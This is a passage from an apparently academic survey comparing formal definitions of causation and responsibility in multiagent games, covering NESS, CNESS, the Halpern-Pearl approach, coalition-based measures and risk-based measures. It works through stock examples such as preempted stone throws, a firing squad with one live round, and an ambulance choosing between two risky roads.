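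We could also stipulate the missing facts. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) applies a NESS test to plans that list one action for each time step, regardless of what other players do. If Jon's plan is to wait and then shoot, he shoots after coffee as well as after tea. The verdicts from such plans are probably the most natural ones for all the cases here: both players are responsible in the open gun case, Ida in the window case, Jon in the shooting case, and all three voters in the open ballot case. The paper also proves that somebody is always responsible under this test unless the outcome was inevitable.

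In these cases, their method gives the same results as the strategy reading does when everyone would have acted the same way regardless of what others did. That assumption is reasonable for voters who had made up their minds, but wrong for a bystander who was waiting for someone else to help first. It can also be hard to apply to a game tree, where an action may be available at one point and not at another. For example, a guard cannot fire a gun that the officer never handed over. Parker and colleagues handle this by letting a player attempt an unavailable action without effect. They note that the strategies in Baier and colleagues' games can express more than fixed lists of actions, but require a larger and more complex model.

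In real cases, investigators have to find out what the players would have done. This may be feasible for software agents, because their strategies are programs that an engineer can restart from a point the play never reached. Mu and Najib's strategies suit this purpose because they specify the odds of each action in every state of the system, including states it never enters. For people, investigators have to rely on evidence such as standing orders, messages sent beforehand and behaviour on similar occasions. If they know what each player stood to gain or lose, they can also work out what a rational player would have done, though the actual player may not have been rational.

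They could also ask the players, but the answers may be unreliable. If B and C both say they would have voted no after any earlier no vote, C is not a cause under the strategy reading. C therefore has a reason to say this, and nobody could disprove it from the recorded votes.

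## Preempted causes and chains of decisions

In the window case, Jon counts as a cause under the strategy reading provided that he would have thrown his stone if Ida had not thrown hers. Although he never threw anything, his strategy guarantees a broken window whatever Ida does, so it is a sufficient set by itself.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar's test for causal backward responsibility has a similar problem. Neither Ida nor Jon could have saved the window alone, because Jon would have thrown if Ida had not, and Ida's stone would have broken it whatever Jon did. They could have saved it together, so they form the only responsible coalition, and the Shapley value gives each of them half of the responsibility.

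Both tests depend only on who could have forced or prevented the outcome. The ends of the tree show that the window broke, but not whose stone broke it. To distinguish Ida's throw from Jon's unused plan, we need to represent the steps that led from the decisions to the damage.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model can represent those steps with variables and equations. For the window, let I, J and W equal 1 if Ida throws, if Jon throws and if the window breaks, and 0 otherwise. The background conditions make I equal 1, and the equations are:

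- J = not I
- W = I or J

Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side but not the reverse. So breaking the window some other way would not make anyone throw a stone.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set I to 0, J becomes 1 and the window still breaks. If we set both I and J to 0, Jon departs from his plan and the window does not break.

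Jon's plan is the equation for J, and only values of variables, such as J = 0, are candidate causes. The plan therefore affects what would have happened but cannot be a cause.

The verdict can change if the modeller chooses different variables or equations. Halpern considers this an advantage because people who disagree about a cause can argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do.

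### Three definitions by Beckers

On Beckers's definition of sufficiency, used earlier for the poisoned tea, the effect must occur whatever values the other variables take. Beckers then defines three kinds of cause:

- X = x is a direct NESS-cause of Y = y if some set of actual values is sufficient for Y = y with X = x in it, but not without it.
- X = x is a NESS-cause of Y = y along a chain of variables from X to Y if each value in the chain is a direct NESS-cause of the next.
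- X = x is a counterfactual NESS-cause, or CNESS-cause, of Y = y if it is a NESS-cause along some chain, and X has an alternative value that would not have been a NESS-cause of Y = y along that chain or along any chain made only of variables from it.

In the actual play, Ida's throw is sufficient for the broken window and the empty set is not, so her throw is a direct NESS-cause. Jon's restraint is not a direct NESS-cause, because removing it from any sufficient set leaves a set that is still sufficient.

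The direct definition fails once we add an intermediate step. Let H equal 1 if Ida's stone hits the glass, so that H = I and W = H or J. Ida's throw is no longer sufficient for the damage, because sufficiency must also cover the case where she throws and the stone misses. The hit is sufficient without the throw. We therefore have to follow the chain, in which the throw is a direct NESS-cause of the hit and the hit is a direct NESS-cause of the damage.

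But a test based on chains alone counts too many things as causes. In the simpler model, if Ida holds back, Jon throws and breaks the window. Her restraint is a direct NESS-cause of his throw, which is a direct NESS-cause of the damage. She would then be a cause of the broken window because she did not break it herself. Beckers finds the same result in a story about two assassins and calls it absurd.

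An earlier definition, by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, dealt with this by requiring that some alternative would not have been a NESS-cause of the outcome. This excludes Ida's restraint as a cause, but it also excludes her throw in the actual play, because her restraint would have led to the same damage through Jon. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* therefore weakens the requirement so that the test considers only the original chain and its parts.

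Ida's throw passes the weaker requirement. It works along the chain I, W, while her restraint would have worked along I, J, W, which includes a variable that is not in the original chain. Her restraint fails when we run the comparison the other way, because I, W uses only variables from I, J, W. The results for the two plays are:

| Definition | Ida throws, Jon refrains | Ida refrains, Jon throws |
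|---|---|---|
| Strategy reading | Ida and Jon | Jon |
| Direct NESS | Ida | Jon |
| NESS along a chain | Ida | Ida and Jon |
| Beckers and Vennekens | nobody | Jon |
| CNESS | Ida | Jon |

CNESS also does well on the other two cases used to compare the three readings. If Ida openly loads a gun and Jon fires it, both are causes. If Ida picks tea and Jon then shoots someone, Jon is a cause either way. Ida is a cause only if Jon would not have shot had she picked coffee.

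In the open ballot, all three yes votes are CNESS-causes. Any two yes votes are sufficient and neither is sufficient alone, so each vote is a direct NESS-cause, and a no vote could never directly help to pass the proposal. This holds whatever the voters planned, so we don't have to ask how B and C would have voted. The result does depend on the voting procedure. If the chair declares the proposal carried as soon as a second yes vote comes in, and the model includes this step, C's vote has no chain to the outcome and is not a cause.

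The window case has the structure of what philosophers call a Frankfurt case. In Beckers's example, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. Had Jones not done so, a secret observer called Black would have given Jones a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Jones could not have prevented the death, yet the poisoning is a cause of it under both NESS along a chain and CNESS. In Braham and van Hees's one-shot game, Black is a cause as well. They reply that this is harmless because the question is about Jones, but Beckers objects that nobody can defend a theory by considering only its sensible results.

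### Two stones and one bottle

The best-known definition of a cause in these models is by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern proved that his 2015 modification is stricter than their two earlier versions, since any part of a cause under it is also a cause under both of them. Under the modified definition, a set of values is a cause of an outcome if:

1. The values and the outcome all actually occurred.
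2. There is a witness, a (possibly empty) set of other variables, such that changing the candidate values while we hold the witness at its actual values would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition with any witness.

In the window case, we can take Jon's restraint as the witness. If Ida does not throw and Jon still refrains, the window does not break, so her throw is a cause.

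The standard example for this definition is a race between two stones. Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. The equations are:

- Suzy's stone hits = Suzy throws
- Billy's stone hits = Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit
- bottle breaks = Suzy's stone hits or Billy's stone hits

Here the witness is that Billy's stone did not hit. If we hold this fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No witness makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's stone breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. The two throws together are not a cause, because Suzy's throw alone meets the second condition. CNESS also makes Suzy the only cause, since her throw leads to the damage through her own hit, while not throwing would have led to it through Billy's.

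Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. On their account, the two form the only responsible coalition, so each gets a share of 1/2. They defend this result in three ways:

- The story leaves out whether either child knew of the other's throw, and whether Billy's decision depended on Suzy's. A game tree has to specify this.
- The witness is not anyone's decision. Billy chose to throw, but he did not choose to miss, and a missing stone cannot act otherwise. Responsibility should depend only on comparisons between things that players could choose.
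- If two assassins shoot someone at the same time, neither knowing of the other, morality and the law would hold both responsible, even if physics decides which bullet arrives first.

The first argument is right about knowledge, but adding detail about what each child knew does not settle this case. Even if we specify that neither child saw the other, we still have to determine whose stone broke the bottle.

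The second argument is right that the verdict depends on steps that nobody chose. If we leave out the hits and write only that the bottle breaks when either child throws, the two throws together are the cause and each throw is part of it. But the witness is only a background condition, and nobody proposes to hold it responsible. The argument also doesn't apply to Jon's unused plan, because there the witness is Jon's own decision not to throw. Baier and colleagues' definition still gives Jon half the responsibility for the window.

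The example of the assassins is persuasive mainly because the shots are simultaneous. If both bullets strike at once, the death is overdetermined, and both shots are part of a cause under Halpern's definition too. Suppose instead that the first assassin kills the victim at noon, and the second, who has no way of knowing this, shoots the body at one o'clock. The victim would have lived only if neither had fired. The game tree is the same as for two simultaneous shots, so each assassin again has a share of 1/2, even though the second did not cause the death because the victim was already dead.

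Baier and colleagues' example gives a good reason to blame both assassins, but it does not show that both caused the death, even if the second is as bad as the first. Beckers denies that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late is responsible for the death, but still considers the act blameworthy. Heitzig and Hiller go further and assign full responsibility for firing an empty gun. Baier and colleagues would find this position harder to adopt, because they make a causal link to the outcome a condition of responsibility.

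### An obedient follower

Halpern's definition has trouble with a different kind of case. Beckers discusses an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders the gang to join in a murder. They all shoot at once, and any one bullet would have killed the victim. With a single follower, the equations are:

- follower shoots = leader shoots
- victim dies = leader shoots or follower shoots

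If the leader had not acted, neither would have fired, so the leader's act is a cause by itself. The follower's shot makes no difference if the leader still fires, so it is not a cause by itself. The two acts together are not a cause either, because a cause may not include unnecessary parts. The leader is therefore the only cause, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable.

Baier and colleagues' test gives the same result, because the leader, acting alone, could have prevented the death and the follower could not. The follower's share is zero, so under this test a player can escape responsibility by firmly planning to copy someone else. Under CNESS, both are causes, since the follower's bullet was sufficient for the death and holding fire would not have been.

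CNESS also avoids the mistake that Beckers found in Halpern's definition, which can count loading a gun that nobody fires as part of the cause of a death by another gun. Under CNESS, loading the gun could belong to a minimal sufficient set only together with firing it, and nobody fired it.

### The bodyguard's antidote

CNESS has its own difficulty with the bodyguard whose old friend, the assassin, poisons someone's coffee only because the antidote is already in it. The equations are:

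- poison = antidote
- survival = antidote or no poison

Under Halpern's definition, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival, because the person dies if we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote. Baier and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because under the equations the person survives whatever the bodyguard does.

They also say the example involves a responsibility void, in which everyone's share is zero. This does not follow from their definition. The person would have died if the bodyguard had withheld the antidote and the assassin had added poison anyway. The two therefore form a responsible coalition, and each has a share of 1/2.

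CNESS agrees with Halpern's definition here. The antidote is sufficient for survival and works along a direct chain. Withholding it would also have led to survival, but through the assassin's decision not to use poison, and that decision is not on the direct chain.

The reason is that this model is identical to the one for the window if we replace "antidote" with "Ida throws", "no poison" with "Jon throws" and "survival" with "the window breaks". Any test that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore give the same result for both. Halpern's definition and CNESS imply that Ida caused the damage and the bodyguard caused the survival. Under the but-for test, neither did so alone. Most people would probably say that Ida broke the window but the bodyguard saved nobody, and no test of this kind can give both answers.

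Separating the cases requires information that neither model contains. Halpern's refined definition also depends on how normal events are. Leaving someone's coffee unpoisoned is normal and throwing a stone at a window is not, so a distinction of this sort might work. The modeller would have to add this information, just as they have to decide which steps to include.

### Turning a causal model into a game

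When Baier and colleagues turned causal models into games, they made every variable a player. This is partly why they saw a stone that misses as a player without choices. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) separates the variables that agents control from those that belong to the environment. It turns a causal model into a concurrent game structure, in which agents can move at the same time and their combined actions determine the next state. Agents move in the order in which their variables depend on one another, and the model's equations determine the values of the environment variables.

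In their example, a car has a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. An obstacle is ahead, and the distracted driver does not brake. The detector signals the assistant, which brakes and prevents a collision. The detector and the assistant are each a but-for cause of the safe outcome. In the game, each can bring about a collision alone by acting differently, provided that the other agents follow their equations.

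Kerkhove and colleagues extend this correspondence from but-for causes to Halpern's full definition. If a group's actions are a cause with a certain witness, the group can avoid the outcome in the game where that witness is held fixed, provided everyone else follows their equations. For example, Suzy can save the bottle in a game where Billy's stone cannot hit it.

They state the result as an equivalence, but the converse also needs Halpern's third condition, which they do not check in their proof. For example, Suzy and an idle passer-by could also save the bottle together, but the pair is not a cause because Suzy could save it alone.

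When the witness consists only of agents' actions, the agents in the cause and those in the witness can together avoid the outcome in the original game. This result helps to explain the disagreement over the window. Ida and Jon together make up Baier and colleagues' responsible coalition, and Halpern's definition picks out the same pair, with Ida's throw as the cause and Jon's restraint as the witness. However, Halpern's definition puts Jon in the background, while the coalition test treats him and Ida equally.

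Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge that their result cannot find causes in general, because one has to know the witness first. So none of this is a new solution to preemption, where choosing the witness is usually the hard part. For example, Suzy's role is obvious once we hold fixed that Billy's stone missed.

### Causes as joint moves

Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, does not use structural equations. At each time step every agent makes a move, and these moves together form one joint move. Rules specify which moves are possible and what they change. The method looks for causes in three steps:

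1. Find the joint move that turned the effect from false to true, after which it stayed true.
2. Work backwards to earlier joint moves that made this one possible or gave it its effect.
3. Replace as many individual moves as possible with "wait", which changes nothing, while keeping what remains sufficient.

In Karimian's version of the bottle story, Suzy has small stones and needs two hits to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one. Suzy picks up her stones and throws one, while Billy picks up his. After a pause they both throw, and the bottle breaks. The method finds two chains, one in which Suzy picks up her stones and throws twice, and one in which Billy picks up his stone and throws it. Neither chain includes both final throws, because either would have been enough.

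For such cases of overdetermination, Karimian proves in general that if two chains differ only in their first joint move, neither of those moves can be a reduced version of the other. For preemption, the thesis covers only one example, in which Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle and Billy throws one step later, and proves that Billy's throw belongs to no chain. But the definition also implies that no move made after the effect has been brought about can ever be a cause, because every chain ends with the joint move that finally brought it about.

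This does not settle the original race between the stones. If Suzy and Billy throw in the same time step and either throw breaks the bottle immediately, each has a chain. To make Suzy the only cause, the modeller has to represent the stones' flight in separate steps, much as Halpern's model needs variables for the hits.

Jon's unused plan is never a cause on this account, because chains contain only moves that players actually made. But the account also cannot count Ida as a cause when Jon shoots someone because Ida ordered tea. He could have fired whatever she drank, so her order neither made the shot possible nor enabled it to have its effect. The method requires the effect to be false at the start, so it does not apply to the survival of the bodyguard's client, who was alive all along.

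Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) connect this approach to the but-for test in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*. They show that the ordinary test can fail because a preempted action brings about the effect once the actual cause is removed. Their modified test removes the preempted actions as well. They prove that either the effect then no longer occurs or the remaining sequence of actions is no longer possible. In the race, the bottle survives once both throws are removed.

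Khan and colleagues are mainly interested in quantities that change continuously, where a preempted cause can come before the actual one. In their example, the core of a nuclear plant starts at −50 degrees. A pipe ruptures after 5 seconds, and the temperature rises by 35 degrees a second. The cooling system fails after 15 seconds, raising the rate to 100 degrees a second, and the core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. They identify the cooling failure as the primary cause, the event that directly brought about the effect. The rupture alone would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 seconds if nobody had repaired the pipe by then. An investigator who removed only the cooling failure from such a history would still find an overheated core, and might wrongly conclude that the failure had made no difference.

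## Chance moves and luck

In the tree with the officer and the guard, suppose that chance supplies a loaded gun, the guard fires it, and the prisoner dies. If the gun had been empty and the guard had fired it, the record of decisions would have been the same, but the prisoner would have lived. The full record is therefore not sufficient for the death, and neither is any smaller set of decisions, so under Heitzig and Hiller's test neither the officer nor the guard caused it.

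No set of decisions is sufficient if the decisions on a bad play could have ended well by luck. In the lists used earlier, a lucky ending with the same record of decisions has an empty list, and no set can share a member with an empty list. Heitzig and Hiller note that there may be no sufficient set when luck plays a role, but they do not examine how this affects the test.

The gun game shows how odd the result is. When Ida secretly loads the gun and Jon fires it, both are causes of the victim's death. If chance loads the gun instead, Jon is no longer a cause, even though he knows and does the same things as before and the victim dies in the same way.

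This violates two of the axioms that Heitzig and Hiller list in their appendix:

- **Undivided factual responsibility:** someone who fires a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, and kills a prisoner, is fully responsible.
- **Independence of others' agency:** a group's responsibility stays the same if a chance move replaces the decision of someone outside the group. (The axiom concerns chance moves with unknown odds, but the NESS test ignores odds in any case.)

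All five measures in the main part of their paper satisfy both axioms. Even strict causation does, because once the gun is loaded, the shot makes the death certain. They suspected that the NESS test violates the axiom about others' agency only where the replaced decision belongs to an information set with several points. But the test also violates it in Ida's case, where she moves first and her information set has only one point.

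Under a test of this kind, the size of the risk makes no difference until it reaches certainty. Someone who picks an option that kills with probability 0.99 over a harmless one is not a cause of the death that follows, because there was a 1% chance of survival. If the probability is 1, the same person is the only cause. Two more of Heitzig and Hiller's axioms are that branches with zero probability should not matter and that a slight change in a probability should not make responsibility jump. The test has to violate one of them. It violates the first if it counts a branch with zero probability as a way things could have ended well. If it ignores the branch, it violates the second, because responsibility jumps from none to all as the risk reaches 1.

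Nearly every real case involves some chance, so the gap is wide. Suppose the machine that counts the secret ballot has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and recording a rejection. All three members vote yes, the machine works, and the proposal passes. None of the votes counts as a cause, although all three would with a perfect machine. A faction could install such a machine to escape responsibility.

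### Ten marksmen and one live round

Baier and colleagues describe a firing squad of ten marksmen who know that exactly one of their rifles holds a live round, but not which one. Chance picks the rifle. Each marksman then fires or refuses, without seeing what the others do, and the prisoner dies if the one with the live round fires.

Suppose all ten fire. Their ten decisions are compatible with ten ends, one for each rifle that could have held the live round, and the prisoner dies in all of them. If we leave any one shot out of the set, the remaining nine don't guarantee the death, because the tenth marksman might have had the live round and refused to fire. Each shot is therefore necessary for the set to guarantee the death, and all ten marksmen are causes.

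Now suppose the tenth marksman refuses, the fourth has the live round, and the prisoner dies. If the tenth had had the live round, the same decisions would have left the prisoner alive. No set of decisions is therefore sufficient for his death, so nobody is a cause, not even the fourth marksman, whose bullet killed him.

An obvious repair is to add the draw to the record. When the tenth marksman refuses, the draw and the fourth marksman's shot are then together sufficient, and each is necessary. Every sufficient set must include the draw, because without it the live round might have gone to the marksman who refused. Once the draw is included, only the fourth marksman's shot is needed, so no other shot is necessary to any sufficient set. The holder of the live round is therefore the only marksman who counts as a cause, as most people would expect.

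But if all ten fire, all ten are still causes, because the ten shots are still sufficient without the draw and each is necessary to that set. A marksman who fired a blank is therefore a cause of the death if everyone else fired, but not if one colleague refused, even though the refusal did not save the prisoner.

A unanimous squad makes the death certain, whereas a single refusal gives the prisoner one chance in ten of surviving. This difference could be offered in defence of the result. It fairly describes what the squad guaranteed, but it is a poor answer to who caused the death, since nine of the ten rifles held blanks.

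The same pattern appears in a voting method that Heitzig and Hiller discuss, in which one randomly chosen ballot decides the result. Under the original test, every vote is a cause of a harmful option's victory if everyone votes for it, but no vote is a cause if one person votes against it and it still wins. Heitzig and Hiller reject strict causation for such methods because strict causation has the same defect, and say it differentiates too little to be of practical use.

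### Chance as a player nobody can blame

Adding the draw to the record treats chance as another player, whose moves can be causes but who cannot be blamed. In the gun case, the record now contains both "the gun is loaded" and "Jon fires", which are together sufficient and each necessary. Jon is therefore a cause whether Ida or chance loaded the gun, so both of the violated axioms now hold in this case. In the officer's tree, the guard also becomes a cause.

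However, the repair makes the verdict depend on when chance moves. Suppose the gun is certainly loaded, but half of all cartridges are duds, and the tree has a chance move for this after the guard fires. The guard fires, the cartridge works, and the prisoner dies. Under the record reading, keeping this chance move fixed also keeps the guard's shot fixed, so the chance move is sufficient on its own and the guard's decision adds nothing. All of the responsibility therefore goes to chance, just as it went to Jon when he could see Ida load the gun.

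The guard is in the same position in both trees, firing without knowing whether a bullet will come out, at even odds. Heitzig and Hiller have an axiom for this too. It lets the modeller shift a chance move with unknown odds to a point before a decision, provided that the player still cannot see the result. They thought their test probably satisfied it. So under the record reading, the repaired test satisfies two more axioms but no longer satisfies a third.

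The conditional reading avoids this problem. "The cartridge works if the guard fires" is compatible with the guard holding fire, so this conditional is sufficient for the outcome only together with the shot, and the guard is a cause in both trees. But this reading has a weakness when every option carries some risk.

### Two roads to the hospital

An ambulance driver has to take a patient across the mountains. The old road is closed with probability 0.4 and the new road with probability 0.1. If the chosen road is closed, the patient dies. The driver knows both probabilities. The game tree shows the driver's choice first and then a separate chance move for each road.

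The driver takes the old road, finds it closed, and the patient dies. Under the conditional reading, with chance in the record, the driver's choice is a cause. The choice and the chance move "the old road is closed if the driver takes it" are together sufficient for the death, but the chance move alone is not, because the driver could have taken the new road and found it open. The same argument applies to a driver who takes the new road and finds it closed, since the old road might have been open. Both drivers' choices therefore count as causes, even though one driver took a larger risk than the other.

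Baier and colleagues deal with chance differently. In their test for causal backward responsibility, they hold the actual chance moves fixed, which works very well for the marksmen. The holder of the live round bears all of the causal responsibility, whatever the other nine did. (If the coalition must also have known how to save the prisoner, only all ten together qualify, and each has a share of 1/10.)

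| What happens to the draw | All ten fire | One refuses, and the prisoner dies |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the record | all ten are causes | nobody is |
| Added to the record | all ten are causes | only the holder of the live round is |
| Held fixed | only the holder of the live round is | only the holder of the live round is |

The definition given by Baier and colleagues fixes only the chance moves that occur in the actual play. When the driver takes the old road and finds it closed, the chance move for the new road never occurs, so the new road could have been open or closed. The test requires an alternative that would have led only to acceptable outcomes, so the driver is not responsible. This is true even if the old road is closed with probability 0.99 and the new one with probability 0.01. Yet if the new road could never close, a driver who took a 1% risk on the old road and had bad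 luck would be fully responsible. Baier and colleagues accept that their theory leaves nobody responsible when the players could not have ensured an acceptable outcome. In games with chance moves, this can happen even when many plays end well.

We could also apply the NESS test with the actual chance moves held fixed. The driver's choice is then sufficient for the death, because chance can no longer open the road. Without that choice, an acceptable outcome is possible, so the choice is a cause. By the same reasoning, the choice of a driver who takes the new road and finds it closed is also a cause. The but-for test requires that the other road would have been open whatever chance did, while the NESS test requires only that it could have been. Neither test depends on how likely that road was to be open.

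### What luck the other road would have had

Perhaps the test should use the probability that the patient would have lived had the driver taken the new road. That probability is 0.9 only if the two roads close for unrelated reasons.

Suppose instead that the same storm can close both roads. With probability 0.1 it is severe and closes both, with probability 0.3 it is moderate and closes only the old road, and with probability 0.6 it is weak and closes neither. Each road is as likely to close as before. In 100 journeys by the old road, the driver finds it closed about 40 times, and on about 10 of those the new road is closed too. The new road would therefore have saved the patient in about 30 of the 40 cases, a probability of 0.75. If the closures had unrelated causes, it would have saved the patient in about 36.

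The answer changes if the closures are connected differently. If the new road closed only on days when the old one was open, perhaps because the roads lie on opposite sides of a mountain and only the windward side gets snow, it would certainly have been open on the day the patient died. Any figure from 0.75 to 1 is consistent with the two risks, and the tree contains only those risks, so it does not determine the answer.

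Whether the closures share a cause matters more for a driver who takes the new road and finds it closed. If the causes are unrelated, the old road would have been open with probability 0.6. If one storm determines whether each road closes, the old road would have been closed too, because any storm severe enough to close the new road also closes the old one.

The record does not show what chance would have done on a road that nobody took, just as it does not show the players' full plans, such as how Jon would have acted if Ida had ordered coffee. A modeller can fill the gap by putting the storm at the start of the tree, hidden from the driver, and stating what each kind of storm does to each road. The storm then belongs to the actual play, and the tests give the same result and no longer need probabilities. Under both Baier and colleagues' test and the NESS test with the storm added to the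 record, the driver's choice of the old road is a cause of the death if the storm was moderate, but not if it was severe.

Baier and colleagues' definition can also make one draw govern two chance points in some cases. It gives information sets to nature as well as to the players. When the play has passed through one of nature's sets, the procedure for checking a coalition fixes nature's choice at every point in that set. But the points in a set must have the same odds, so the definition cannot link a risk of 0.1 to a risk of 0.4 in this way.

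An investigator can often find out what a storm did to the road not taken by inspecting that road, but can't find out in this way how an untossed coin would have landed or whether an atom would have decayed if it had had the chance. It is far from clear that there is any fact about these outcomes, so a theory of responsibility that needs such a fact may depend on something that doesn't exist.

### Responsibility as added risk

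The remaining repair measures how much the decision raised the probability of the bad outcome, instead of asking what would have happened otherwise. Vallentyne (2010) takes this approach in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, partly because he distrusts accounts that appeal to circumstances that never arose. He also argues that sufficiency is too crude. Puncturing a tyre in excellent condition and puncturing one that was about to fail both ensure a flat tyre, but the first raises the chance of a flat much more.

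Heitzig and Hiller adopt the idea because they want to assess outcomes that occur only with some probability. In Hiller and Heitzig's later paper, they add that it gives degrees of responsibility directly, whereas the NESS test gives only yes or no. The first of their four graded measures works in three steps:

1. At each point in the tree, find the guaranteed probability of the bad outcome, which is the lowest probability that is still achievable if everyone chooses as well as possible from there on. Chance moves with unknown odds count as going well.
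2. For each decision, calculate how much it raised this guaranteed probability.
3. Add up the increases for all the decisions that a player or group made on the play.

Before the driver chooses, the guaranteed probability of death is 0.1, because the driver can still take the new road. Taking the old road raises it to 0.4, so the driver's responsibility is 0.3. A driver who takes the new road has zero responsibility. Responsibility also no longer jumps when death becomes certain. If the alternative is harmless, an option that kills with probability 0.99 scores 0.99, and one that kills for certain scores 1.

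| Test, with the chance moves after the choice | Old road taken, patient dies | New road taken, patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| NESS, decisions only | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS with chance in the record, record reading | not a cause | not a cause |
| NESS with chance in the record, conditional reading | a cause | a cause |
| Baier and colleagues | not responsible | not responsible |
| Probability that the other road was open, unrelated causes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
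| Probability that the other road was open, one storm | 0.75 | 0 |
| Increase in guaranteed probability | 0.3 | 0 |

Heitzig and Hiller describe their first measure as in line with Vallentyne's conception, but the two can give different figures. Vallentyne compares the chance of the outcome after the choice with its chance just before, which depends on how inclined the person was to choose each option. If the driver had a 90% inclination to take the old road, the risk of death before the choice was 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37, and taking the old road raised it by 0.03. If the inclination was 10%, the risk was 0.13 and the choice raised it by 0.27. Because Heitzig and Hiller refuse to attach probabilities to anyone's choices, their figure is 0.3, the limit of Vallentyne's as the driver's inclination towards the old road approaches zero.

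Vallentyne then divides the luck that turned the risk into a death in proportion to the sources of the risk. For the driver with a 10% inclination, the choice contributed 0.27 of the final risk of 0.4, so the driver is responsible for 67.5% of the death. For the driver with a 90% inclination, the share is 7.5%. As the inclination approaches zero, the share approaches 75%, which is also the probability that the new road would have been open in the one-storm case.

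It is hard to accept that a habitually reckless driver is less responsible than a careful one who makes an exception. Vallentyne accepts this for a first choice, arguing that nobody has chosen their initial inclinations. He replies that responsibility builds up over a history of choices. If someone has a 90% inclination to make a choice each time, the chance at the start that they will make it 32 times in a row is only about 3%, so the choices together account for nearly all of the result. This reply helps with habits that people have built up for themselves, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty for the first choice.

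His account also covers overdetermination. Suppose each of two people has a 1% chance of deciding to shoot a victim, and either shot would be fatal. If both decide at the same moment, each raises the probability of death from 1.99% to 100%, so each is almost fully responsible. If one decides first, the death is already certain when the other decides, so the second to decide bears no responsibility for it, even if their bullet arrives first.

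### Where the added risk misleads

In the driver's case, the increase in guaranteed probability is the same whether or not the patient dies. Heitzig and Hiller welcome this because they think luck should not affect responsibility, but it means that their measure does not identify what caused a particular death. In their example, someone can rescue a stranger at once or hesitate. Suppose the stranger has a 0.2 chance of drowning during the hesitation. A rescuer who hesitates scores 0.2 whether they then save the stranger or arrive too late, although in the second case an immediate rescue would certainly have prevented the death. A rescuer who hesitates, gets another chance and walks away scores 1.2, because the measure adds up the failures.

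Responsibility also depends on when the chance move occurs. If a chance move has loaded the gun before the guard fires, the shot raises the guaranteed probability of death from 0 to 1. If the gun is certainly loaded but half the cartridges are duds, the shot raises it only from 0 to 0.5. The guard's responsibility is therefore 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the guard has the same information in both. Likewise, if the marksmen's live rifle is chosen at random before they fire, its holder bears all of the responsibility. If we treat it as chosen afterwards, as with the random ballot, each shot adds 0.1 to the guaranteed probability of death, and each marksman who fires has responsibility 0.1, whether or not a colleague refuses.

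Heitzig and Hiller acknowledge that the measure depends too much on timing. In the 2021 version, Hiller and Heitzig take the lowest probability over all the points that the player to move cannot tell apart, but the measure still depends on timing. When the members vote in the order A, B, C in the secret ballot, the earlier version assigns full responsibility to B, because B's vote settled the result. The 2021 version assigns it to C instead, although the proposal had already passed when C voted.

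In games without chance moves, the earlier version is the same as strict causation, because the guaranteed probability is always 0 or 1 and rises to 1 at the decision that made the outcome certain.

A more serious problem is the treatment of unknown odds. Suppose a plant operator can use a valve that fails with a known probability of 0.01 or a new type whose failure rate nobody knows. The known valve raises the guaranteed probability of a leak to 0.01, while the new one leaves it at zero because it might never fail. The operator can therefore avoid responsibility by choosing the new valve. Heitzig and Hiller themselves point out that the measure favors options with unknown odds. Their second measure starts from the worst case, so the operator bears less responsibility for choosing the known valve, but it assigns no responsibility to someone who throws a stone at a window that another stone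 may already have broken.

### Two cars on snow

Mu and Najib combine the NESS test with added risk. They use stochastic games, in which all players act at the same time and chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend on the actions. Strategies can also be random, so a player might brake with probability 0.3.

At the snowy junction, braking would have stopped one car with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. Neither car braked, and their degrees of responsibility were 0.64 and 0.24 respectively, a total of 0.88. With only one player, the calculation reduces to the increase over the best available option, so the ambulance driver would again get 0.3.

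The degrees also don't depend on the order of the cars' choices, as Heitzig and Hiller's first measure does. When the tree shows the first car's choice before the second's, with the skidding last, that measure gives the first car 0.48 and the second 0.40. With the cars in the opposite order, it gives the first car 0.80 and the second 0.08. The averages over the two orders, 0.64 and 0.24, equal Mu and Najib's figures because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which players can join a group.

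Mu and Najib's yes-or-no test works less well when chance is involved. It still requires some group's strategies to guarantee the outcome, so the outcome must occur in every course of events with positive probability. If neither car brakes, the crash is certain and both are responsible. But suppose the first car brakes and skids, the second does not brake, and they collide. The crash had a probability of 0.2, so no group's strategies guaranteed it, and under this test neither car is responsible. The graded measure assigns 0 to the first car and 0.08 to the second, because the second car would have cut the risk from 0.2 to 0.12 by braking.

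Randomness in a player's own strategy can have the same effect. If the first car brakes with probability 0.01 and the second never brakes, the probability of a crash is still 0.992. The degrees of responsibility fall only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.634 for the first car and from 0.24 to 0.238 for the second. But under the yes-or-no test, neither car is responsible any more, because the first might have braked and stopped in time.

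## The power to prevent an outcome and the power to guarantee it

Committee members cannot control how their colleagues vote and often cannot predict it. Some tests of responsibility therefore depend only on what a player or group could have ensured, whatever the others did.

### Forward and strategic backward responsibility

Baier and colleagues define two such tests for coalitions whose members pool their information:

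- **Forward responsibility** concerns the whole tree before anyone has moved. A coalition has it if its members have a joint strategy that leads only to acceptable ends, whatever the other players and chance do, and no smaller part of the coalition has one.
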